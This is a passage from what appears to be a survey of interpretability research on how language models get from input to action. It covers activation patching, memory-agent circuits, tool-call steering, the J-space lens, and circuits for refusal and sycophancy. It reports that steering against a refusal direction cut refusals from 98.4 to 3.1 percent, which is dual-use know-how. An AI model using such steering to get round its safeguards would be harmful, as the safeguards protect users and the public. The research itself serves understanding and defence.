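Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a changed answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30 percent of the probability. This excludes copies that merely disrupt the model. They also dropped every item where the model got any of the four prompts wrong.

### From truth value to answer word

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the change was abrupt. At layers 20 to 22 (59 to 65 percent of the depth), the mapping donor never changed the answer in English, while the double donor changed it in 97 to 100 percent of cases. At layer 23 (68 percent), the mapping donor changed the answer in 99 percent of cases and the double donor in none. So the last token seems to hold the result of the test through layer 22 and the chosen word from layer 23 on.

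The chain starts earlier, at the position of the number. Copying the activation there had its largest effect at layers 14 and 15 (41 and 44 percent of the depth) and no effect by layer 20, presumably because attention had already carried the result to the last token. The known chain therefore runs from 41 to 68 percent of the depth, and the truth value is its only known intermediate state. Changing the truth value controls nearly the whole response, but the response is only one word. The number of feature-to-feature steps is unknown because residual-stream patching copies whole vectors without dividing them into features.

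The researchers repeated the test in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B with prompts in six languages, keeping the answer words in English. For each of the 18 combinations of model and language, they chose the layer where the outcome donor had the most effect. Seventeen combinations passed, which required the double donor to change at least 60 percent of answers at that layer and the mapping donor to change at most 20 percent.

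The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the double donor changed 57 percent. In this model, the truth value is clearest at layer 23 of 36 (64 percent), and the answer word takes over only at layer 30 (83 percent). The outcome donor works almost equally well at every layer in between, so small differences determined which layer the rule selected, and Tamil passes too when layer 23 is used.

The same boundary appeared in Gemma-3-4B when the answers were "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", and when the rule divided numbers into three ranges with three answers. This is good evidence that the model holds something separate from the answer word, but it is less clear what. In the two-answer rules, a number above 5 always makes the condition true, so a signal for "large number" would pass the same tests as a signal for "condition true".

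Thavarasa and Sukumar note that copying the vector between rules with different thresholds would settle this question, but they did not run that test. For example, 6 satisfies "greater than 5" but not "greater than 7", so if the vector carries a truth value, copying it from the second rule to the first should change the answer even though the number is the same. They tested other thresholds, membership in a set of numbers, and a rule about vowels only with the outcome donor, which cannot distinguish a truth value from an answer word.

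### A direction that works for one pair of words

To find the selector, the researchers trained a few directions at the layer where the answer word takes over. If Q is a matrix with these directions as its columns, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, the intervention is

patched vector = base vector + Q Qᵀ (donor vector − base vector)

Only the part of the vector along the chosen directions changes. Training adjusts Q until the model gives the answer that the donor's mapping requires. A single direction was enough to produce that answer for all 32 test items with "dog" and "cat" in each of the three models. Applying the same directions to prompts with "fox" and "owl" changed at most 1.3 percent of answers.

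The perfect score on "dog" and "cat" would have been misleading by itself. Suppose the direction measures support for "dog" minus support for "cat", with a value of 2 when the answer is "dog" and −2 when it is "cat". Swapping the values between two prompts then swaps their answers, whatever numbers the prompts contain. With "fox" and "owl", both prompts have a value near zero, so the swap does nothing. Testing on numbers outside the training set would not reveal this problem, because the answer words stay the same.

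The results in Gemma fit this explanation. The learned directions partly aligned with the difference between the two answers, with cosine similarities of 0.15 to 0.39. In Gemma-3-4B, the English "dog" and "cat" direction also worked in 97 to 100 percent of cases when the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese but the answer words stayed the same.

In Qwen3-8B, the similarity was only 0.01 to 0.09, so its direction must work in some other way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one possibility, in which a patch changes the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose direction a is 1 on one prompt and −1 on the other but affects nothing, while direction b is 0 on both prompts but would change the answer if it were active. Training might find the direction halfway between them, (a + b)/√2. Copying the first prompt's value along this direction into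 the second adds

(2/√2) × (a + b)/√2 = a + b

This raises a from −1 to 0 and b from 0 to 1, so b changes the answer, although it had no effect on the answer to either original prompt. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Qwen3-8B.

Training on one pair of words may be too narrow to reveal a shared selector, so Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a direction on "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" together in Gemma-3-4B. One direction worked perfectly for both pairs but changed less than 1 percent of answers with "fox" and "owl". With "flag" and "approve", 0 to 46 percent of answers changed, depending on the number of directions. The higher rates may be due to these words' similarity in meaning to "block" and "allow".

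The experiment could still have missed a reusable selector. In all these rules, the first answer named is the correct one when the condition is true. A signal meaning "use the first answer" would have the same value in the base prompt and the mapping donor, so it would look like a truth value, and training on the mapping donor could not find it. A rule that names the answers in the opposite order, such as "output cat unless the number is greater than 5, in which case output dog", would distinguish this signal from a truth value.

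Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a similar standard to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads made correct answers about adding and subtracting times much less likely. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then copied the heads' activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying them from a control prompt that also required subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the heads seemed to carry general context rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly, although only about half of the planned model-task combinations had the full set of controls.

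### Choosing what to do with a memory

When an agent has long-term memory, its choices about what to store have more lasting consequences. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies mem0, an open-source memory system that calls a language model for three operations. Write extracts facts from a conversation. Manage compares each new fact with a stored one and chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Read answers later questions from the stored facts. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B chose UPDATE and overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while Qwen3-8B correctly chose NONE.

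The researchers traced these operations in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and in two Gemma-3 models. They built attribution graphs from per-layer transcoders, which lack the incentive of cross-layer transcoders to skip steps. For each operation and model, they used 200 prompts that the model had handled correctly and kept 30 percent of the graphs for testing. On those, they set the ten features that recurred most often to zero and observed the probability of the model's original first token. They then calculated

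causal gap = |average change without the circuit's features − average change without random features from the same layers|

For Manage in Qwen3-0.6B, the two changes were −0.209 and +0.050, so the gap was 0.259.

In Qwen3-8B, the main path for Manage runs from layer 14 to layer 35 of 36, with layer 18 as the only known intermediate step (39, 97 and 50 percent of the depth, respectively). Features in layers 13 to 18 respond to the content of the facts regardless of the decision, while some features in layers 19 to 28 are associated with particular operations. The main path skips layers 19 to 28, so it does not show how the content features activate the operation features.

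Mao and colleagues tested three operation features on the held-out graphs. They counted a feature as predicting its operation if it was among the 50 most influential features in the graph. The F1 score combines precision (the share of these predictions that were correct) with recall (the share of that operation's graphs in which the feature ranked in the top 50).

| Feature for | Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
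|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPDATE | 28 | 0.733 | 0.917 | 0.815 |
| DELETE | 27 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| NONE | 27 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.818 |

The DELETE feature was influential whenever the model chose DELETE, but 40 percent of the graphs in which it was influential led to another operation. The scores measure association, so they do not establish that any one of these features can change the decision. The causal gap measures the combined effect of ten features, but the model may still choose UPDATE over NONE when UPDATE becomes less probable. In Qwen3-8B, the gap for Manage was 0.172, but the researchers did not report how often the chosen operation changed.

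### Routing before content

The choice of operation had a detectable circuit in smaller models than the other two tasks did.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

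In Qwen3-0.6B, the confidence intervals for Write and Read include zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories, but only larger ones can reliably extract or use the facts in them. Within Qwen3-8B, however, content features appear in earlier layers than operation features, as they would in a chain from meaning to action.

If the conclusion is right, a small model may confidently choose a valid operation without a sound understanding of the facts, as in the hiking example. But Qwen3-0.6B still recalled 54 percent of facts and answered 34 percent of questions correctly in the full memory system, so it must process content somehow. A choice among four fixed words probably relies on the same few features each time, while extracting any possible fact may involve many different ones. The graphs also hold attention fixed, although the model relies heavily on attention to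 bring facts to the answer.

A second memory system, A-MEM, supports this more cautious reading. Its Write operation, which produces structured notes with keywords instead of free sentences, already had a substantial causal gap in Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers therefore claim the order only for mem0. Gap sizes are also hard to compare across the Qwen3 models, because the researchers used a different kind of transcoder for the 0.6B and 14B models than for the other two. In Gemma-3-4B, switching the kind of transcoder lowered the gap for Manage from 0.41 to 0.34.

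Manage seems fairly separate from the content operations in mem0. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, Write and Read share a group of late features. In Qwen3-14B, the 30 most common features for Manage did not overlap with the 30 most common for Write. Mao and colleagues used this separation to find the cause of wrong answers in Qwen3-8B. They ablated each operation's features in turn while the model answered, and attributed each failure to the operation whose ablation had the largest effect. This method identified the right operation in 76.2 percent of 193 failures, compared with 73.1 percent for a language model that read the full record.

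### Is the selector reusable?

A selector can be separate from content processing without being reusable across systems. In A-MEM, the Manage call decides whether a new note should change existing ones, and its circuit has the same two stages as in mem0. But the two systems shared only three or four of their top 30 Manage features in the three smaller Qwen3 models, and none in Qwen3-14B. For Read, they shared 11 to 14. The two-stage organisation carried over better than the features did, though A-MEM's Manage call also rewrites text as well as making a choice.

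The memory graphs identify individual features, but that study did not test a case where the condition and the action disagree. A feature for UPDATE might represent a conflict between two facts, or it might promote the word "UPDATE". Swapping the meanings of the operation names in the prompt would distinguish these, much as the mapping donor does for "dog" and "cat". In that simpler task, residual-stream patching separated the condition from the answer but did not identify the features for either. Neither study shows a general action selector, even though the dog and cat experiment found a separable condition.

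Such a selector may lie in how attention heads search the prompt. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied heads in the middle layers of Llama-70B that search a list for a requested kind of item. They copied these heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In tests with such object categories, the model selected the item that matched the copied request in 86.3 percent of cases. The two original prompts had different correct answers, so the queries could not simply have carried over an old answer.

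This selector works with new words because it responds to their meaning. The heads performed almost as well when the request was for a profession, at 83.6 percent, but reached only 4.1 percent when it was for a rhyme. The earlier rule arbitrarily pairs a large number with a dog, and these heads may not be able to use such a pairing. Separability may also differ between models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing heads with particular roles in logical reasoning caused selective damage in Qwen3, but the roles were not cleanly separated in Llama 3.1.

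Some action signals do transfer when the actions begin with the same output. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B chooses between calling an external tool and replying directly. They changed one verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", so that the model stopped calling the tool. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions at layer 24 (67 percent of the depth) to get a vector for calling a tool. Adding this vector made the model begin a tool call on every held-out request that it had answered directly, and subtracting it prevented every call.

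After rescaling, the same vector worked in every test with web searches, database queries and emails. Its effect was weaker in longer conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it prevented 36.7 percent of calls and adding it triggered a call in 70.0 percent of turns that would otherwise have been text replies. However, every call starts with the same special token, so the vector may transfer between tools for the same reason that the "dog" and "cat" direction transferred between languages.

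Gong and colleagues combined residual-stream patching with transcoders to trace how this signal arises. The template for formatting tool calls makes a call likely by default. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features in layers 21 to 23 (58 to 64 percent of the model's depth) that suppress this tendency. Later heads and feed-forward features then turn the remaining signal into the opening token. Removing the five most suppressive features raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" requests from zero to 25.5 percent. The link from meaning to action is short, but these features account for only part of the decision.

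A model's choice of which tool to call seems to depend on signals for particular tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations over two or three requests for each tool and steered with the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models, this changed the call to the intended tool for 56 to 78 percent of pairs. In the middle layers of three models, removing the part of the direction that directly promotes tool names barely weakened the effect, so these signals are more than early versions of the output words. They are still specific to each tool or group of tools. Steering could not separate "send_email" from "send_message", and on a set of real programming interfaces it often reached the right domain, such as finance, but reached the right interface in at most about a third of cases.

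## Behaviours that a short link does not explain

Adding a direction to a model's activations can make it call a tool or refuse a request, but this does not show how the model produces that direction on its own. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, therefore split the path into two halves, one from the prompt to the direction and one from the direction to the response. They studied refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer chat model.

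### Before and after a direction

At each token, the researchers measure how far the activation extends along the direction:

z = v · h

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the unit-length direction, and z is the coordinate. A reconstruction circuit is a set of connections before that layer that gives z its normal value. A transmission circuit is a set of later connections that carries a change in z to the generated words. The researchers searched for both with EAP-IG. The connections run between attention and feed-forward outputs, so the circuits show which components matter but not which features.

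They measure faithfulness much as Marks and colleagues did, but outside the circuit they use activations from a corrupted run instead of averages. They count a circuit as faithful if it reaches 85 percent. They also corrupt only the circuit to see how much depends on it.

The refusal experiment used a direction at layer 15, 54 percent of the way through the model, and a corrupted run without that direction. Restoring 699 of 260,956 possible connections, or 0.27 percent, recovered 98.8 percent of the coordinate. Corrupting only these connections removed 93.9 percent of it.

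Earlier connections might also influence refusal without going through the coordinate. To test this, the researchers took the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, a different set from the 699. Corrupting them reduced refusals on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8 to 20.3 percent. The log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.943 to −9.734, while corrupting random sets of the same size had almost no effect. When the researchers then restored only the layer-15 coordinate at every prompt token, the log-odds rose to 4.099:

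share recovered = (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2 percent

Nearly all of these connections' influence on this measure therefore passes through one number per token. The researchers did not repeat the restoration on generated responses, so it is unclear how many refusals it would bring back.

The second half of the path is also compact. Steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.4 to 3.1 percent. When the steering could act only through a circuit of 8,000 later connections, about 4 percent of those possible, the rate still fell to 9.4 percent. Blocking these connections cancelled the steering completely.

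Splitting the search at the direction also gave a smaller circuit for the whole path. The 699 connections, joined to 10,000 later ones, reached a faithfulness of 85.6 percent. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connections to match this with complete paths. The direction therefore seems to be a useful place to divide the computation, although the second half received the whole layer-15 activation, not just the coordinate.

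These results show that the path is narrow, but not that it is short. A circuit of 699 connections can still contain a chain that passes through every layer up to the fifteenth, and nobody has counted the steps in that chain. The corrupted run is also artificial, since replacing a harmful request with a harmless one would change much more than the refusal direction. The 699 connections may therefore be only part of what turns a harmful request into a refusal signal.

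### Where sycophancy comes from

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared different inputs by asking each question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. They computed a direction from the average activations at layer 20 (71 percent of the depth) during the two kinds of response. They used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to score how sycophantic the answers were.

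Steering with this direction lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. A circuit of 2,998 connections produced almost the whole effect by itself, lowering the score to 39.4. Blocking the circuit brought the score back to 80.0. The path from the steered direction to the response is therefore even more compact than the one for refusal.

The path that forms the direction is much broader.

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
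|---|---|---|
| Layer of the direction | 15 (54%) | 20 (71%) |
| Largest reconstruction circuit tested, or smallest faithful one | 699 connections, 98.8% faithful | 14,656 connections, 77.1% faithful |
| Transmission circuit | 8,000 connections | 2,998 connections |
| Effect of changing only the coordinate | recovers 94.2% of the lost refusal signal | removes 29.7% of the shift towards sycophantic answers |

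The counts are only roughly comparable, because the two directions lie at different layers and the researchers corrupted the runs differently. The counts also depend on the search method. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections for the sycophancy direction reconstructed 97.9 percent of its coordinate, but they did not form complete paths from the input. Many circuits in other studies also consist of high-scoring components that were not required to form complete paths, which may be why they look compact.

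To measure the coordinate's share of the ordinary effect, the researchers used stored answers and computed

margin = average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer − average log-probability per token of the normal answer

The margin was 0.2508 with the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 with the opposite one, a difference of 0.3968. The researchers then replaced some or all of the layer-20 activation in the run with the sycophantic instruction with values from the other run. Replacing only the coordinate removed 29.7 percent of the difference, replacing everything else removed 48.5 percent, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8 percent.

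A direction can control a behaviour while explaining little of it. Suppose the support for a sycophantic answer is z + u, where z is the direction's contribution and u is the contribution of everything else. An instruction raises z by 0.3 and u by 0.7, so it works mostly through u, and resetting z removes only 30 percent of its effect. But because z does affect the answer, a researcher can produce the full effect by raising z by 1.0 and leaving u unchanged.

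When the researchers traced circuits directly from the instructions to the answers, they found a similar gap. Corrupting a circuit of 9,776 connections lowered the sycophancy score from 82.0 to 20.4, so the behaviour depended on that circuit. Keeping only that circuit gave a score of 27.4. The researchers had to keep 99,979 connections to preserve most of the behaviour, which gave a score of 75.1 compared with the normal 80.5.

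A short path from a steered direction to a response is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same path without steering. The stronger claim, that one link accounts for most of a behaviour, fails for sycophancy in this test. However, the model was instructed to be sycophantic, and a model that flatters users without being told to may rely on other components.

### Answers that need an unstated fact

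Some responses depend on a fact that the prompt does not contain. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin".

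The results of the interventions fit this graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

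The chain from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin" has no more steps than the bomb trace, and Texas is its only known intermediate step. Unlike in the bomb trace, recognising Dallas does not favour any particular response until the model has processed what the question is about. If the prompt asked for the state's largest city, the same Texas features would have to lead to a different answer.

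A shortcut to "Austin" runs alongside the two-step route. The model may have memorised part of the association between Dallas and Austin, in which case both routes contribute to the answer. The shortcut could also be an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder. The California experiment shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes on the original prompt.

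Arithmetic gives a clearer case of an indirect link mattering more than a direct one. In an academic citation, Haiku had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. A feature that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active, although the text contained no addition problem. Suppressing this feature changed the prediction, mainly through its effect on features for the sum, because its direct effect on the predicted year was weak. Replacing it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

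A feature can contribute to both a short link to the wrong answer and a longer chain to the right one. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continued with "27". The features for 4 + 5 push the model to output "9", but features that recognise a longer expression allow later parts of the circuit to use 9 as an intermediate result. A researcher who looked only at the direct effect of the 4 + 5 features would wrongly predict "9".

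### Planning a rhyme

An intermediate result can also influence the response long after the model computes it. In one of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". The sound of "it" activated rhyme features, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku began the second line.

At the end of the line, the candidate features activated other features that promote the word "rabbit". The known chain therefore has three steps between the sound and the final word: the rhyme, the planned word and the activation of features that promote it. The chain also spans several forward passes, because the model generates the rest of the line between planning the word and producing it.

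The plan affects more than the last word. Haiku wrote that the character's hunger "was like a starving rabbit", and the "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording so that it led to "habit" instead. These interventions worked only at the line break, where the planned-word features were active.

To test how generally such features control the line, the researchers activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases and often changed the sentence structure to fit. However, the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some of the planned words.

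### Harder problems and the use of depth

If difficult problems require longer chains, models should use more of their layers to solve them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly with the Llama 3.1 models. In one experiment, they skipped a layer and measured the change in what each later layer added to the residual stream:

relative change = ‖normal contribution − contribution after the skip‖ / ‖normal contribution‖

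In the 70-billion-parameter model, layers in the first half strongly influenced later ones. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another and even less on the computations at later tokens, although skipping them still changed the predicted word. The researchers conclude that the first half combines information and the second mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next word.

They also computed a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer influences later tokens:

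depth score = Σ (layer number × importance) / Σ importance

In a hypothetical model with four layers, importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 20 / 10 = 2. If a harder problem reversed these values, the score would be 30 / 10 = 3. But in Llama, the score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to connect to answer a question. Each level had 20 examples.

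When Csordás and colleagues erased the information at individual tokens of an arithmetic problem, all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the model. If the model had solved the problem one operation after another, the later numbers should have remained important in deeper layers. They infer that the model processes every problem with a fixed circuit and does not build on its earlier results.

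The depth score alone does not fully support that conclusion. The score measures influence on later tokens, so it could miss a chain that runs entirely at the last token of the prompt and ends in the next word. A layer's total output may also hide a few features that build on one another. The study also found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a computation, which suggests that the usual training of language models affects how they use depth.

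Other studies disagree about whether models use more of their depth on harder tasks. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found roughly the same effective depth for ordinary language understanding, school mathematics and competition mathematics. It also found no significant difference in depth between base models and versions of them trained to write long chains of reasoning. The trained versions may reason for longer by generating more tokens, without using more of the network for each one.

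*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models handle the easier parts of a task in earlier layers. For multiple-choice questions, they settle on the valid answer letters early and choose among them later. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on questions about family relationships and found that they used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relationships grew longer. The evidence was strongest in GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers had trained on the task without trying to preserve their general language ability.

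The conflict is partly about what counts as using depth. A model can narrow the answer to a plausible set in its early layers and still need many more layers to find the correct one. A layer can also have a large effect without computing anything new. None of these measures counts the steps from one feature to the next, so fixed use of depth is compatible with both short chains and long ones that occupy the same layers for every problem.

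### Concepts that a model could put into words

The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, can detect some intermediate concepts without training a dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

For every layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

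J = average of (change in the final residual stream / small change at this layer)

word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

The matrix W converts the final residual stream into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies W directly to an earlier layer, which works poorly if that layer represents concepts differently from the last one. The matrix J corrects for this difference. Averaging over prompts also favours concepts that the model could express in many contexts over those that happen to affect one answer.

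Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer. To test a direction, the researchers swap its coordinate with another direction's. For example, if an activation has a coordinate of 3.0 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap changes them to 0.5 for "spider" and 3.0 for "ant" and leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6.

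The same kind of swap put the expected new answer first in 70 percent of 50 two-step questions in both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers compared these swaps with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before computing the answer.

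They also estimated the intermediate concepts by another method and split each estimate into two parts. The part made up of lens directions accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed 61 percent of the answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the relevant lens directions from responding to it. Most of the effect on the answer therefore comes from the small part that corresponds to words.

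When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest at about 71 percent of the depth, 42 at about 79 percent, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Separate activation patching experiments found the same order. This is evidence of serial computation within a single forward pass, whereas Csordás and colleagues inferred a fixed computation. The disagreement could be due to the studies' different models or to their methods, since the lens tracks particular numbers while the depth score combines the effects of whole layers.

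The same method found at least one intermediate step, the strategy, between a reported feeling and a choice of action. The model had previously chosen option A, and the prompt said that the result had made it either happy or sad. It could then choose A again or switch to B. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and swapping these concepts reversed the choice in both cases.

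### Tasks that fail and tasks that continue

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can describe. It typically contains about 25 active directions and accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations. In Sonnet 4.5, it holds stable, abstract concepts from about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth. After that, it mostly reflects the next word.

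To see which tasks depend on this part, they swapped concepts while the model answered different questions about the same kind of text. For Spanish passages, they replaced "Spanish" with "French". For passages with fixed-width lines, they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

| Text | Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish passage | Name the language | Spanish | French |
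| Spanish passage | Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Spanish passage | Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Spanish passage with a French sentence | Say whether the language changes | Yes | Yes |
| Lines of a fixed width | State the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| Lines of a fixed width | Give the first letter of the number | F | S |
| Lines of a fixed width | Continue the text with line breaks | Normal line breaks | Normal line breaks |

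Results were similar across eight passages for the language tasks and eleven for the line-width tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four language tasks, including the two that the swap hardly affected. In the line-width tasks, numbers appeared in the lens only when the model had to report the count or use it to answer another question.

The researchers then removed the ten most active word directions at each token over a range of layers. They did not remove the directions for words that the model was already likely to output next, so that the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its final choice of words. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model also became much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, scoring well below the smaller Haiku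 4.5.

Sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance did fall on some other tasks, including TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, so the distinction is not simply between reasoning and recall. Performance on mathematics problems held up better when the model could write down intermediate results than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

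In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, describes an independent attempt to repeat some of this work. The attempt raises a problem for the two-step questions, because in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the final answer was always more effective than swapping the intermediate concept.

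Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained closely related pairs such as France and Paris. If a model represents Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city", replacing France can also change the capital directly, even if the model never takes two separate steps. This explanation is less likely for Claude, given Anthropic's comparison of when the two swaps take effect, but it may apply to other models. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic also failed in Qwen, although Nanda notes that experimental errors or the model's weaker abilities could explain this. He still considers the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results persuasive.

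*J-Space* (2026), a community article, applied the lens to Gemma-3-4B while the model completed a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The lens's top word was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34, or 65 to 71 percent of the depth. The article did not swap the concept in Gemma, so the result shows that the lens can read the concept at those layers, but not that the model uses it.

### Automatic processing and short links

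The split between the two groups of tasks supports a limited form of the claim about short circuits, in which they may explain routine behaviour but not most high-level behaviour. A model can recognise something in a text and respond to it without using the concepts that the lens detects, as when it continues a passage in Spanish. The model does need those concepts to answer questions that require an unstated fact or a new combination of facts, so a single fixed link from recognition to response cannot explain how it answers them.

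Even for routine tasks, the evidence for short links is indirect. To place line breaks correctly, the model has to track the number of characters and compare it with the line's width, which may take many steps. The swaps show only that these steps don't depend on the number words the lens can read. They could still involve a long chain of other features.

The lens may also miss concepts that the model uses. It has one direction for each token, but many concepts have no single-token name. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked least well for numbers, either because the model processes small numbers elsewhere or because it represents them differently from the number words. If a swap has no effect on a task, the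 model may be using a concept that the lens misses.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in language models could be defined as processing that is independent of the J-space. By that definition, automatic tasks must still work when researchers remove the J-space, so the result is not evidence of how many steps those tasks take. Counting the steps would require tracing the features behind the tasks.

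The 14 tasks in the removal experiment did not include refusal, so it is unclear which side of the split refusal belongs on. It often looks routine, with a familiar kind of request leading to a familiar opening. But after chat training, words for safety concerns appear in the J-space while the model is still processing the user's message. If those concepts help cause the refusal, the model may be assessing the request more flexibly than the short traces suggest.
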